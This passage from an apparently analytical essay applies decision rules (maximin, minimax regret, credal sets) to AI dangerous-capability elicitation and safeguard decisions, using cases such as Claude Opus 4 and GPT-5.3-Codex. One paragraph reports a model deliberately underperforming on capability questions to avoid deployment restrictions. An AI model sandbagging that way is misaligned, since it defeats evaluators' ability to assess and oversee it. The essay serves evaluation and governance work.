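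Counting a missed capability as a loss of 100 changes the worst state from the capability being absent to its being present. The table scores the ten-method case both ways, with gains positive and losses negative. On the left, missing the capability counts as zero and finding it counts as a gain of 80, the amount that finding it saves. On the right, missing it counts as −100.

| Plan | Prize scoring: absent | Prize scoring: present, last method works | Prize scoring: worst | Loss scoring: absent | Loss scoring: present, last method works | Loss scoring: worst |
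|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| Try five methods, then release | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −105 | −105 |
| Try all ten | −10 | 70 | −10 | −10 | −30 | −30 |
| Assume present at once | −20 | 80 | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 |

The two halves are the same except that every "present" figure on the right is 100 lower. Under a single prior, this lowers every plan's expected value by the same amount and doesn't change their order, which is why Ross could treat a penalty for missing an object as a reward for finding it. Maximin ranks plans only by the worst figure in each row, so the order can change, and here it reverses. The best plan under prize scoring is to release at once, while under loss scoring it is to assume the capability is present, or to try all ten methods if that isn't an option.

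Minimax regret does not have this weakness. It depends only on the differences between results in the same state, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains. Subtracting 100 from every result in a state leaves those differences unchanged.

Loss scoring is the right choice for anyone who counts harm to the public, because victims of an attack end up worse off than before, unlike a shopper who overlooks a bargain. A developer that expected other people to bear the harm might see its own outcomes more as the left half shows them, and maximin would then give it a reason not to test. A regulator should ask whose losses a developer's worst-case argument includes before accepting it.

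### What developers do when they cannot rule a capability out

The companies come close to maximin when they explain in their documents why they applied safeguards without proof that the capability was present. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy required stronger protections for any model that had reached a capability threshold or that the company had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below it.

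Anthropic thought Opus 4 might be near the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons because the model was clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some stand-in tasks for weapons work, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested before. It also said that models take longer to assess as they approach a threshold. It wanted to have the protections ready before it was certain it needed them, and to start improving them in use. Anthropic continued evaluating the model after the release and said it might return to its baseline protections if they proved sufficient.

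OpenAI made a similar decision about cybersecurity in February 2026. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three sets of tests with early-warning ("canary") thresholds: professional hacking challenges, attacks on real web-application flaws, and complete operations against simulated networks. OpenAI considers strong results on all three necessary but not sufficient for its "High" rating. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds. It succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated-network scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex.

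On the other hand, Irregular, an outside security lab, found that the model solved none of the challenges on a separate benchmark of multi-stage attacks. Irregular had tried fairly hard to elicit capabilities on its other tests, allowing up to 1,000 turns per challenge and resuming runs in which the agent gave up. But Apollo Research, another outside group, reported that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about its capabilities, in some cases reasoning about how to avoid restrictions on its deployment. OpenAI treated the model as High because it could not rule out the capability. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less cautious, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

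The Astra case shows what further testing can add after a precaution. When OpenAI announced the precautions in August 2026, it said it would bring in government agencies and outside safety organisations to test the model. OpenAI then found that Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra discovered and used two unknown flaws while attempting it. Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke both. This evidence settled the question the precautions had left open, and OpenAI released the model with strengthened protections on September 3 (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

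### Where practice departs from maximin

A developer following maximin would have applied the safeguards to all of these models before testing them. Real developers test first and assume the worst only when results come close to a threshold. OpenAI judged GPT-5.2-Codex to be below High, and Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4, tested alongside Opus 4, did not approach the thresholds of concern. Both companies also use evaluations to rule out more serious possibilities. Anthropic determined that Opus 4 did not need the next higher level of protection, and OpenAI ruled out a High rating in AI self-improvement for GPT-5.3-Codex.

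Remaining doubt also doesn't always lead to a higher rating. In a later assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. It gave the related Claude Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as the previous version.

The developers' stated reasons fit two accounts. They may use evidence to decide whether a possibility belongs in the ambiguity set, and reason from the worst case only once it is included. They could equally have a rough probability in mind, and apply safeguards when it is high enough that release has the higher expected loss. In the numerical case, safeguards are better than untested release at any probability above 0.2.

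It is even harder to explain with maximin why developers keep testing once the safeguards are on. Suppose a further test adds 1 to the developer's losses but, if it clears the model, lets the developer remove safeguards early and avoid a loss of 10. Testing reduces the expected loss if the chance of clearing the model is above 0.1. In the worst case, the test doesn't clear the model and the developer is 1 worse off, so maximin rules it out. The rule therefore gives no value to the prospect of returning to baseline protections, which Anthropic hopes to do.

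Published safety policies give little guidance on how much elicitation is enough. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that seven of twelve policies address elicitation, which it describes as an intention to test in ways that do not underestimate a model's full capabilities. OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, says the company designs its elicitation to detect the capability levels it considers dangerous. An evaluator who has found nothing in nine rounds of elicitation could not tell from such an aim whether to run a tenth.

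Anthropic's 2025 requirement was more useful in one respect, because it specified that the safeguards would apply if testing ended without an answer. This made assuming the capability was present the default and removed some of the temptation to stop early and call the result reassuring. The company still had to judge what counted as "sufficiently far below". A stated limit on acceptable risk would help with that judgment, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave all twelve companies it reviewed less than 25% for defining one.

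### Needless safeguards and irreversible harm

Leonard Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic", and Manski objects that it ignores trial data "whatever they may be". Ignoring likelihood can increase the total loss across many models. If five of 100 models like the one in the numerical case have the capability, applying strong safeguards to all 100 results in a total loss of 2,000, though the safeguards are unnecessary for 95 of them. Running one round on each model and releasing those with empty results has an expected total loss of 480.

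Needless safeguards burden users. Anthropic expected the filters on Opus 4 to block some legitimate content and add moderately to computing costs. It later described the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 as "still stricter than would be ideal", and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, wrote that something like 5% of ordinary queries set them off. The safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex send some high-risk traffic to a less capable model and require some users to verify their identity. Some of the users affected are defending computer systems. If safeguards slow them enough for an attack to succeed, the precaution also has a bad worst case, which the fixed figure of 20 leaves out.

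The usual reply is that some harms cannot be undone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that older high-risk industries became safer by learning from accidents, and that irreversible or global harms from AI could remove the chance to learn. This changes the comparison of 2,000 with 480, because the cheaper plan releases, on average, 3.5 of the five dangerous models without strong safeguards. If one of those models helps somebody start a pandemic, the money saved on the 95 harmless models will not make up for it.

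That is a good argument against setting the loss from a missed capability at only 100, but a weak one for maximin. If the loss were 10,000, an evaluator who weighs probabilities would prefer safeguards to untested release whenever the chance of a hidden capability exceeded 0.002. Under maximin, the developer chooses safeguards whenever the loss from a missed capability exceeds the loss of 20 from safeguards, whether it is 21 or 10,000. The developer would therefore accept a certain loss of 20 to avoid even a remote chance of losing 21. Gamma-maximin, which takes the worst case over a range of probabilities, is somewhat sensitive to the size of the harm.

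Anthropic with Opus 4 and OpenAI with Astra put safeguards in place first and continued testing with them active. Irreversibility supports this order better than maximin does. A developer can relax a filter next month if the model turns out to be harmless, but it cannot undo an attack that the filter would have stopped. The case for this order also depends on later tests being worth running, which they never are under maximin.

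## Minimax regret and how many methods to try

Maximin ranks plans by how much the evaluator could lose. Minimax regret ranks them by how much of that loss the evaluator could have avoided. Leonard Savage set out the measure in 1951. A plan's regret is the gap between its result and the best result available to someone who knew the true state. In losses,

regret of plan d in state s = L(d, s) − the smallest loss that any available plan has in state s

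Someone who knows the state knows whether the model has the capability and which methods can reveal it. But if a method works three times in ten, even this person can't predict which rounds will succeed.

In the numerical case, releasing a model with a missed capability loses 100, while safeguards would have lost 20, so the regret is 80. Applying safeguards to a harmless model loses 20, while releasing it without them would have lost nothing, so the regret is 20. Minimax regret picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Under this rule, needless safeguards therefore count as a mistake, though a smaller one than a missed capability. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) calls minimax regret a reasonable choice when a prior is hard to form.

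The formulas below come from the sources named with them. Their application to elicitation, and all the figures for the numerical case, are original.

### One method

Auster and Che begin with a single closed box that costs c to open and holds either a prize worth u or nothing. For an evaluator, the box is an elicitation method, c is the cost of trying it, and u is the value of finding the capability (80 in the numerical case). We assume for now that the method always works if the capability is there, and that the developer will apply strong safeguards only if the evaluator finds it.

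The evaluator can make two mistakes. Trying the method on a harmless model wastes c. Not trying it on a dangerous one forfeits u − c. If the evaluator tries the method with probability x, the average regret is

x × c if the capability is absent

(1 − x) × (u − c) if it is present

Raising x increases one of these regrets and reduces the other, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. That happens at x = (u − c)/u, where the largest regret is c(u − c)/u. With u = 80 and c = 1, the evaluator tries the method with probability 0.9875, and the largest regret is also 0.9875. Randomising is only slightly better here than always trying the method, which has a largest regret of 1.

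Real methods often fail on a model that has the capability. Suppose the evaluator has one method with a detection rate of 0.3 and can repeat it. If the capability is absent, stopping after k rounds has a regret of k. If it is present, someone who knew that would keep going until the method worked, at an average total loss of 23.3, so an evaluator who stops after k unsuccessful rounds has an average regret of 76.7 × 0.7^k. The fixed number of rounds that minimizes the larger of these two regrets is seven, with a regret of 7 if the capability is absent and 6.3 if it is present. At six rounds, the regret if it is present would be 9.0. Under the same assumptions, maximin requires 23 rounds, and the single-prior rule requires one, five or nine, depending on the prior.

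### Many methods

With several methods, the evaluator can also go wrong by trying them in the wrong order. Auster and Che allow any pattern of prizes among the boxes, but they prove that the worst case never needs more than one prize. If a state has several prizes, removing all but the easiest to reach doesn't hurt someone who knows the state, because that person would go straight to that prize anyway. The searcher does no better and may do worse, because there are fewer prizes to find. Regret therefore stays the same or rises. So the evaluator only has to guard against states where the capability is absent or exactly one method reveals it.

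Suppose there are n methods, each costing c. The evaluator either tries none or, with probability x, works through all of them in random order until one succeeds. If the capability is absent, the average regret is x × n × c. If it is present, finding it takes (n + 1)/2 attempts on average, where someone who knew the right method would need one. The average regret is then

(1 − x) × (u − c) + x × (n − 1) × c/2

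Setting the two equal gives the rule that Auster and Che derive for the limit in which costs become identical:

- If u is greater than (n + 1)c/2, search everything with probability (u − c)/(u + (n − 1)c/2).
- If u is less than (n + 1)c/2, do not search.

When only one method can work, each failure makes the remaining methods more promising. If the search was worth starting, the evaluator should therefore continue until one works or all have been tried.

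The table applies the rule with u = 80 and c = 1. The last column is for a version with independent methods, explained below.

| Number of methods | Average cost of finding a capability known to be present | Probability of searching | Largest regret | Probability of starting if methods are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.988 | 0.99 | 0.988 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 0.935 | 9.35 | 0.987 |
| 50 | 25.5 | 0.756 | 37.8 | 0.983 |
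| 100 | 50.5 | 0.610 | 61.0 | 0.975 |
| 158 | 79.5 | 0.498 | 78.8 | 0.962 |
| 160 | 80.5 | 0 | 79.0 | 0.961 |

Under minimax regret, an evaluator searches less when there are more methods to try. Someone with a single prior would never react this way, because they can always ignore an extra method. Under minimax regret, each extra method is another place where the capability could be while the evaluator looks elsewhere. With 160 methods, finding a capability that is certainly present costs 80.5 on average, which is more than the find is worth. In that range, the capability is certainly present in the worst case that Auster and Che identify. The evaluator therefore gives up because nothing indicates where to look, not because they doubt there is anything to find.

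The drop from about one half to zero barely changes the largest regret, which is 78.8 just before the drop and 79.0 after it. An evaluator near the threshold therefore loses almost nothing by choosing either way.

The rule depends mainly on the total cost of the methods, so it matters little whether an evaluator counts prompting as one method or as twenty. Splitting each of the ten methods into two at half the cost changes the probability of searching only from 0.935 to 0.938. Searching stops being worthwhile when the cost of trying everything reaches about twice the value of a find, or 160 here. An evaluator whose whole list costs far less than that should nearly always run it.

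### When costs differ

Elicitation methods rarely require the same effort. A new prompt may take an afternoon, and a fine-tuning run may take weeks. These differences make searching worthwhile again, because the evaluator can use them to decide where to begin.

Suppose that one of the 160 methods still costs 1, but the other 159 now cost 41 each. No method has become cheaper, yet the evaluator now tries the cheap one with probability 0.5, up from zero. Missing a capability that the cheap method would have found forfeits 79. Missing one that only an expensive method would have found forfeits just 39, because finding it would have cost 41. The evaluator therefore has most reason to regret skipping the cheap method. Auster and Che prove more generally that a list on which every method costs more can lead to more searching than a cheaper list whose costs are nearly equal. They suggest that online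 shops could help overwhelmed customers in the same way, by recommending where to start.

The order of the methods also depends on how much their costs differ. If prompting costs 1 and fine-tuning costs 10, the evaluator starts with probability 0.878, always with prompting, and after a failure nearly always goes on to fine-tuning. If the two methods cost 10 and 11, the evaluator randomizes the order, trying the cheaper one first about 53% of the time, because a fixed order would leave the evaluator too exposed to a capability that only the later method reveals. For longer lists whose costs rise by smaller and smaller steps, Auster and Che find that the searcher tries the cheap options one at a time, possibly stopping between them, and treats the expensive ones as a single group to search completely or not at all.

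### If the methods are independent

The worst case of one hidden prize makes the methods' results depend heavily on one another. Auster and Che also solve a version in which every box has the same unknown chance of holding a prize, independently of the others. With m boxes left, the searcher opens another with probability

m(u − c)^m / ((m − 1)(u − c)^m + u^m)

and makes this choice again after each empty box. The worst chance of success per box is c/u, or 1 in 80 for the evaluator.

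Extra methods now discourage the search far less, as the table's last column shows, because each one adds another chance of success as well as a possible failure. The probability of starting is still 0.96 with 160 methods, but it falls to 0.48 with 500 and to 0.003 with 1,000. Here too, it approaches zero as the number of methods grows.

The assumption that methods succeed or fail independently is doubtful for a single dangerous capability. If the model lacks the capability, every method will fail, so a failure of prompting is some evidence about whether tools will help. The version that assumes independence is better suited to searching for any one of many unrelated weaknesses.

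Another simplification is that a find is all or nothing, whereas elicitation may reveal only part of a capability. Auster and Che show that even if a reward can take any value between zero and u, stopping at once remains optimal when the list of equally costly options is long enough that u is at most (n + 1)c/2. For shorter lists, the searcher must also decide how good a partial find has to be before stopping. In the two-box case, they find that this threshold should be random when u is more than four times c, as it is here. A fixed threshold would leave the searcher open to finds just below it, which prolong the search needlessly, and to finds just above it, which end the search too soon.

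### A capability that testing cannot reach

So far we have assumed that the developer applies safeguards only after finding the capability, and that some method can reveal it. We now restore the assume-present option and, for the moment, consider only two states: the capability is absent, or it is reachable with a detection rate of 0.3. Someone who knew the capability was present would apply safeguards at once and lose 20. Running up to eight rounds, and releasing the model if none finds the capability, has a regret of 8 in the harmless state and about 7.8 in the dangerous one. Without testing, the lowest maximum regret the evaluator can achieve is 16, so elicitation halves it. Maximin, by contrast, ruled out even a perfect test.

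The advantage disappears once the ambiguity set includes an unreachable capability. Consider any plan, however complicated. Let K be the average number of rounds it runs when every round comes up empty, and let s be the probability that it then ends with safeguards. Since every round comes up empty whether the capability is absent or unreachable, K and s are the same in both states. The regrets are

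K + 20s if the capability is absent

K + 80(1 − s) if it is unreachable

Four fifths of the first regret plus one fifth of the second equals K + 16, because the terms in s cancel. The larger of two numbers can't be less than their weighted average, so the largest regret of any plan is at least K + 16. The only plan that can achieve 16 runs no rounds and applies safeguards with probability 0.8. Its regret is also 16 if the capability is reachable, so 16 is its largest regret. Each round of elicitation on an empty run raises the lower limit by the round's full cost.

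The final choice matches a formula in Manski's *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022). When the data don't show which of two actions is better, minimax regret gives each action a probability equal to the other action's largest regret divided by the sum of the two largest regrets. Wrongly releasing the model has a regret of 80 and wrongly applying safeguards has a regret of 20, so safeguards get a probability of 80/100. The largest regret is then 80 × 20/100 = 16. If the evaluator refuses to randomise, Manski's answer is to take the action with the smaller largest regret, which here means always applying safeguards, with a largest regret of 20.

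Manski's paper also explains why more testing with the same methods does not help. Econometricians separate statistical problems, which shrink as a sample grows, from identification problems, which remain even with unlimited data of the same kind. A capability that current methods cannot reach is an identification problem. Manski's two remedies are stronger assumptions and new kinds of data. For an evaluator, a stronger assumption would be an argument that shrinks the ambiguity set, and new data would come from a method that reaches what the current ones cannot.

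Such an argument does not have to rule out the unreachable state. Suppose the evaluator can show that in this state outsiders are also unlikely to reach the capability, so the average loss from missing it is 30 instead of 100. Missing a reachable capability still loses 100. The evaluator could then run up to five rounds and, if all were empty, apply safeguards with probability 0.25. The largest regret would be about 12.9, compared with 16 for the best plan without testing. Evidence about attackers' methods can therefore make elicitation worthwhile even when running more empty rounds would not.

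The result also shows a weakness in the minimax regret rule, which considers only the largest regret across the states. The plan of no testing applies safeguards with probability 0.8 and has a regret of 16 in every state. Running one round first, and applying safeguards with the same probability if it finds nothing, raises the regret to 17 in the absent and unreachable states but lowers it to 12.2 in the reachable state. Many evaluators would take that trade if they thought the capability was probably reachable, but minimax regret rejects it because the largest regret rises from 16 to 17.

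Removing the assume-present option changes the answer again. If the developer will not apply safeguards unless the evaluator finds the capability, an unreachable capability causes a loss of 100 whatever the evaluator does. Because that loss is unavoidable, it adds nothing to regret. Under minimax regret, the evaluator therefore runs seven rounds, the same number as if the unreachable state were not on the list, whereas maximin allowed none.

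### Experiments whose data can settle the question

Adusumilli studies a problem in which more data always help. An experimenter compares two treatments, pays for each observation, and decides how to divide the observations, when to stop and which treatment to adopt. The question of when to stop sampling and act goes back to work such as *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949). Adusumilli extends it to treatments whose average effects are entirely unknown.

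Under minimax regret, the experimenter divides observations in proportion to how much each treatment's outcomes vary, and does not change the division as results come in. The experiment ends when

N × D ≥ 0.536 × (σ₁ + σ₀) × ((σ₁ + σ₀) / 2c)^(1/3)

Here N is the number of observations so far, D is the difference between the two average outcomes, σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the outcomes, and c is the cost of an observation relative to the benefit of adopting the better treatment. The experimenter then adopts whichever treatment has the higher average. The formula is exact in a continuous-time model and approximate for real experiments in which c is small.

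An evaluator could use this to choose between two scaffolds before a long elicitation campaign. Suppose each scaffold's scores have a standard deviation of one point, and a test run costs a thousandth of what a one-point improvement would be worth over the campaign. The threshold is then about 10.7. The evaluator could stop after 22 runs if one scaffold led by half a point, but would need 108 runs if it led by a tenth of a point. If runs cost eight times as much, the threshold would halve.

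Under minimax regret, the threshold stays the same however long the experiment lasts. The experimenter treats a long tie between treatments as noise and carries on as if the experiment had just begun. An experimenter who starts from a bell-shaped prior over the treatments' effects instead takes a long tie as a sign that the treatments are about equally good, and stops. Adusumilli argues from this contrast that a prior can change even the general character of the best rule, which is a reason to want a rule that does not depend on the choice of prior.

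Stopping this way needs about 40% fewer observations on average than a fixed-size experiment with the same regret from the final choice. The rule picks the worse treatment about 23.5% of the time. Both figures assume the prior under which the rule does worst, where the difference between treatments is large enough to matter but hard to detect. The error rate doesn't depend on what observations cost, because cheaper observations make that worst-case difference smaller.

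An error rate of nearly one in four is acceptable when the treatments are almost equally good, but not when testing for weapons capabilities, where a miss is always serious. More fundamentally, any difference between the treatments in Adusumilli's problem eventually shows in the data, while the difference between an absent capability and an unreachable one never does. The 40% saving therefore gives no reason to keep testing for that difference.

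### Guarantees as a share of the optimum

*Robust sequential search* (Schlag and Zapechelnyuk, 2021) studies a searcher who draws offers one at a time from a fixed but unknown distribution, can always go back to the best offer so far, and loses value by waiting. The paper measures a rule by the ratio of its expected payoff to the most that a searcher with a given prior could expect, taking the lowest such ratio over all priors and all possible histories of offers. The best rule guarantees at least one half of the optimum when offers can take only two values, and at least one quarter for any distribution. The guarantee rises above two thirds if the searcher starts with an option worth more than a sixth of the highest possible offer.

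The searcher achieves this by stopping with a probability that rises with the best offer found. Either choice could be a mistake if made with certainty, since better offers may or may not lie ahead. The searcher also draws no conclusions about future offers from past ones, because there are always possible distributions under which even a long record barely helps predict the next draw. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk prefer a ratio to a difference because it lets them compare performance across histories and scales.

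An evaluator who runs repeated elicitation attempts and keeps the highest score is in a similar position. But the guarantee assumes that every attempt draws from the same distribution, and the cyberattack agents that Kang and colleagues tested gained less and less from continuing in the same way. A guarantee of one half is also weak for safety, since an evaluator who found half of what the best search would have found could still call a dangerous model harmless. The ratio also cannot be applied to the losses in the numerical case, because the best possible loss on a harmless model is zero and even one round of testing would count as infinitely worse.

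### How the list of options changes the answer

Regret is measured against the best available option, so adding an option can change the choice between two others even if nobody takes the new one. In the two-state case with a detection rate of 0.3, the evaluator ran seven rounds when safeguards could be applied only after finding the capability, and eight when they could also be applied without finding it. The evaluator never used the added option, but it improved the best available outcome for a dangerous model, because someone who knew the model was dangerous could now apply safeguards without testing first.

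A larger example is more troubling. Suppose testing cannot help, and a developer must choose between safeguards and ordinary release without randomising. Safeguards are the minimax regret choice because their largest regret is 20, compared with 80 for ordinary release. Now suppose the developer could also publish the model's weights, which would gain 70 if the model is harmless and lose 200 if it is not.

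| Option | Result if harmless | Result if dangerous | Largest regret without the new option | Largest regret with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | −20 | −20 | 20 | 90 |
| Ordinary release | 0 | −100 | 80 | 80 |
| Publish the weights | +70 | −200 | Not available | 180 |

Publishing has by far the largest regret, so the developer doesn't do it. But including it as an option changes the developer's choice from safeguards to ordinary release. A developer that wanted to avoid safeguards could therefore add an attractive but reckless option. A developer that wanted to avoid testing could pad the list of methods, since raising the number of methods from 10 to 100 cuts the probability of searching from 0.935 to 0.610.

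Defenders of the rule can answer that forgoing an opportunity is a real loss. If publication was really an option and the model was harmless, choosing safeguards did give up 90. Auster and Che likewise describe a searcher who gives up when faced with a long list as responding rationally to a harder problem. That reply has some force for a shopper choosing among real products, but much less when the party under scrutiny also writes the list. A regulator using minimax regret would have to fix both the options and the methods before testing, and exclude any option it would not permit.

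### Tossing a coin over safeguards

Applying safeguards with probability 0.8 means releasing the model without them one time in five, at random. Few boards would want to defend that after an attack, but randomising is hard to avoid under minimax regret. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* proves that, for a large class of problems in which the data cannot determine the best policy, every minimax-regret rule randomises for at least some results. The paper also offers a minimax-regret rule that randomises as little as possible within a large class of such rules.

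Manski also interprets the probability as the share of a population that receives each treatment, so a planner might give one treatment to 80% of people and another to the remaining 20%. Doctors could defend that as diversification. A developer could not do the same by leaving a fifth of a model's users without safeguards, because attackers would look for the unguarded route and the harm could be nearly as great as if no users had safeguards. Applying the split across many separate models fits the arithmetic better, but any dangerous model in the unguarded fifth would still do its full damage.

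The figure of 0.8 also assumes that only average regret matters. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) studies a criterion that squares regret before averaging, which penalises results that vary a lot. If the data are uninformative and the two treatments are equally risky, the paper finds that treating a fixed half of the population is better than letting noise in the data decide. In the developer's coin toss, the squared regret is 400 for needless safeguards and 6,400 for a missed capability, so the two averages are equal when the probability of safeguards is about 0.94. An evaluator who gives large mistakes this extra weight would therefore release without safeguards about 6% of the time instead of 20%.

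The simplest reply is to refuse to randomise. That raises the largest regret from 16 to 20 and leads to safeguards every time. For a public decision about a severe harm, this seems acceptable, because the developer can explain the decision without appealing to a random draw. The rule then gives the same result as maximin, no elicitation and full safeguards, as long as the unreachable state stays in the set with its full loss.

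### Deciding again after an empty round

In the example with ten methods of equal cost, the evaluator randomises once, starting with probability 0.935 and then trying every method. But if the evaluator reapplies the rule after one failure, they face a new problem with nine methods. Auster and Che show that the worst-case prior for this new problem gives more weight to the capability being absent than the original worst-case prior would after the same failure. The evaluator therefore has a reason to randomise again, and may then quit a search they would have finished under the original plan.

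An evaluator who does this without foreseeing it starts with the same probability of 0.935 but, if every method fails, tries all ten only 67% of the time. Auster and Che also analyse a searcher who foresees the problem and cannot prevent it. Applied to the ten methods, their formulas have this evaluator start with probability 0.988, to make up for the risk of quitting later, and try all ten 88% of the time if every method fails. The largest regret rises only from 9.35 to 9.36, so when the list is short and the methods take few resources, reconsidering does little harm to an evaluator who foresees it. With a long list, Auster and Che find that searching stops at a number of options no higher than under a binding plan, and possibly lower. The independent version avoids the conflict because its searcher already decides afresh before every box.

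Adusumilli has two replies. First, experimenters can often commit to a plan. Regulators require drug companies to follow a preset plan in clinical trials, and an AI developer could likewise register an elicitation plan. Second, the original plan remains the best one if the experimenter keeps the original worst-case prior and updates it as results arrive. The problem arises only when someone picks a new worst case at each step. Sets of priors raise a wider version of this problem. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk avoid it by requiring their guarantee to hold after every history, so the searcher never needs to commit to a plan.

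A randomised decision about safeguards needs a binding commitment more than a search does. A developer that draws "safeguards" and dislikes the result can find a reason to reconsider and draw again. If the rule gives release a 20% chance, the chance that at least one of three draws favours release is 49%. Anyone who adopts the rule would have to draw only once, in public, from a source that the developer cannot influence.

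## Using a range of probabilities instead of one

Maximin and minimax regret ignore the probability that the capability exists, even when the evaluator has a rough idea of it. An evaluator who can't choose between 0.05 and 0.5 may still be confident that 0.9 is too high. They can represent that knowledge with a credal set, which contains every probability distribution they do not rule out. The lower probability of an event is the smallest that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. In the numerical case, the set contains every prior from 0.05 to 0.5.

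The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley did much to develop this approach. Levi did not think of a credal set as an approximation of some exact belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* quotes his view that sometimes "making a numerically determinate judgement would be unwarranted and arbitrary". Walley explained lower and upper probabilities through prices. If a bet pays 1 when the model has the capability, an evaluator with this credal set would buy it for less than 0.05 and sell it for more than 0.5. The evaluator would not commit to either at prices in between, whereas a single prior leaves no such gap.

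When evidence arrives, the evaluator applies Bayes' theorem to each distribution separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each hold one exact opinion and update it in the usual way. With a detection rate of 0.3 per round, nine rounds that find nothing lower the range from 0.05–0.5 to 0.002–0.039.

### What each rule allows

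The committee's members may still disagree about what to do. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several ways to choose. The table restates four of them in terms of losses. The results for elicitation, here and below, are original calculations.

| Rule | Plans it allows | Rounds allowed in the numerical case |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma-maximin | The plan whose highest expected loss across the set is lowest | 9 |
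| E-admissibility | Every plan that is best under at least one distribution in the set | 1 to 9 |
| Maximality | Every plan, unless some other plan is better under all the distributions | 1 to 9 |
| Interval dominance | Every plan, unless its lowest expected loss exceeds another plan's highest | 0 to 17 |

Economists usually trace gamma-maximin to Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, who derived it from axioms about choice in 1989. To apply it here, take a plan of up to k rounds that ends in release if all of them are empty. At prior p, its expected loss is

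(1 − p) × k + p × (23.3 + 76.7 × 0.7^k)

The second bracket is the average loss if the model has the capability. It is larger than k for any plan of up to 23 rounds, so the highest prior, 0.5, is the least favourable for all those plans. The evaluator therefore acts like someone with a single prior of 0.5 and runs up to nine rounds, with an expected loss of at most 17.7.

This makes gamma-maximin easier to defend than a single prior, because the evaluator has to justify only the upper end of the range. Changing the lower end from 0.05 to 0.01 or 0.4 makes no difference to the decision. The evaluator runs five rounds if the upper end is 0.2 and ten if it is 0.6. Above about 0.65, the evaluator applies safeguards without testing, as someone with a single prior that high would. If the range runs from 0 to 1, gamma-maximin becomes ordinary maximin.

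E-admissibility allows any plan that is best under some prior in the range, which here means any number of rounds from one to nine. Maximality allows the same plans here. Interval dominance is much more permissive because it compares one plan under its most favourable prior with another under its least favourable prior. It allows release without testing, whose expected loss could be as low as 5, even though a single round of testing is better under every prior in the range.

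When the upper prior is 0.5, none of the four rules selects assuming the capability is present, because that option loses 20 under every prior, while the nine-round plan loses between 9.9 and 17.7.

The rules do not always agree this well. Troffaes gives an example with a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7. One bet pays 2.35 whatever happens. Gamma-maximin selects it because its worst expected payoff is the highest available, and maximality also allows it. E-admissibility rejects it because no single probability of heads makes it the best bet. A gambler can expect 2.4 however the coin lands by choosing at random between two other bets, with a 0.2 chance of taking one that pays 4 on tails and a 0.8 chance of taking one that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. An evaluator using gamma-maximin should therefore check whether the chosen plan is best under at least one prior.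 The nine-round plan passes this check.

### When the rule leaves the choice open

An evaluator who uses E-admissibility may stop after one empty round or continue to the ninth, because at every point in between, stopping is best under the lowest prior and continuing is best under the highest. This accurately reflects the disagreement between the priors, but it also lets a developer stop whenever the money runs out and call the decision rational.

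The evaluator can't rank the permitted plans, which is different from finding them equally good. If they were equally good, a small discount on testing would be enough to decide between them. But when each round costs 5% less, one round is still the best plan at a prior of 0.05, and nine rounds is still the best at 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this test of small improvements to distinguish options that nobody can rank from options that are equally good.

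The evaluator therefore needs a second rule for choosing among the permitted plans:

- Continue until every prior in the set favours stopping. This gives nine rounds.
- Stop as soon as any prior favours stopping. This gives one.
- Apply minimax regret, measured against the best plan for each prior. This gives six, with an expected loss at most 2.5 above the best available at any prior in the set.

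The rule of six is a reasonable compromise if the same people bear the burden of needless testing and the harm from missed capabilities. The case for nine is stronger if the public would bear that harm, because nine requires the developer to satisfy the most worried member of the committee before release. The evaluator should choose between the rules before testing, because choosing afterward would give it another way to justify stopping early.

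Choosing step by step can cause a worse problem. The philosopher Adam Elga described someone who has no idea how likely a coin is to land heads. This person can take a bet that wins 15 on tails and loses 10 on heads, and then another with the payoffs reversed. Taking both guarantees a gain of 5, but permissive rules seem to allow refusing each bet in turn.

A similar problem arises in elicitation. Suppose the credal set runs from 0.05 to 0.8 and the evaluator can apply safeguards at any time. Testing is the better choice at a prior of 0.5, so the evaluator may start by testing. If the first round finds nothing, the prior of 0.8 falls only to 0.74, where safeguards are still the better choice, so the evaluator may then apply them. Each step is permissible, but together they lose 21 whether or not the model has the capability, while applying safeguards at once would have lost 20.

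According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers respond to Elga with decision rules that forbid refusing both bets, while others defend rules that allow it. An evaluator can avoid the problem by comparing complete plans at the start, because testing once and then applying safeguards regardless of the result is not the best plan under any prior.

### A range of detection rates

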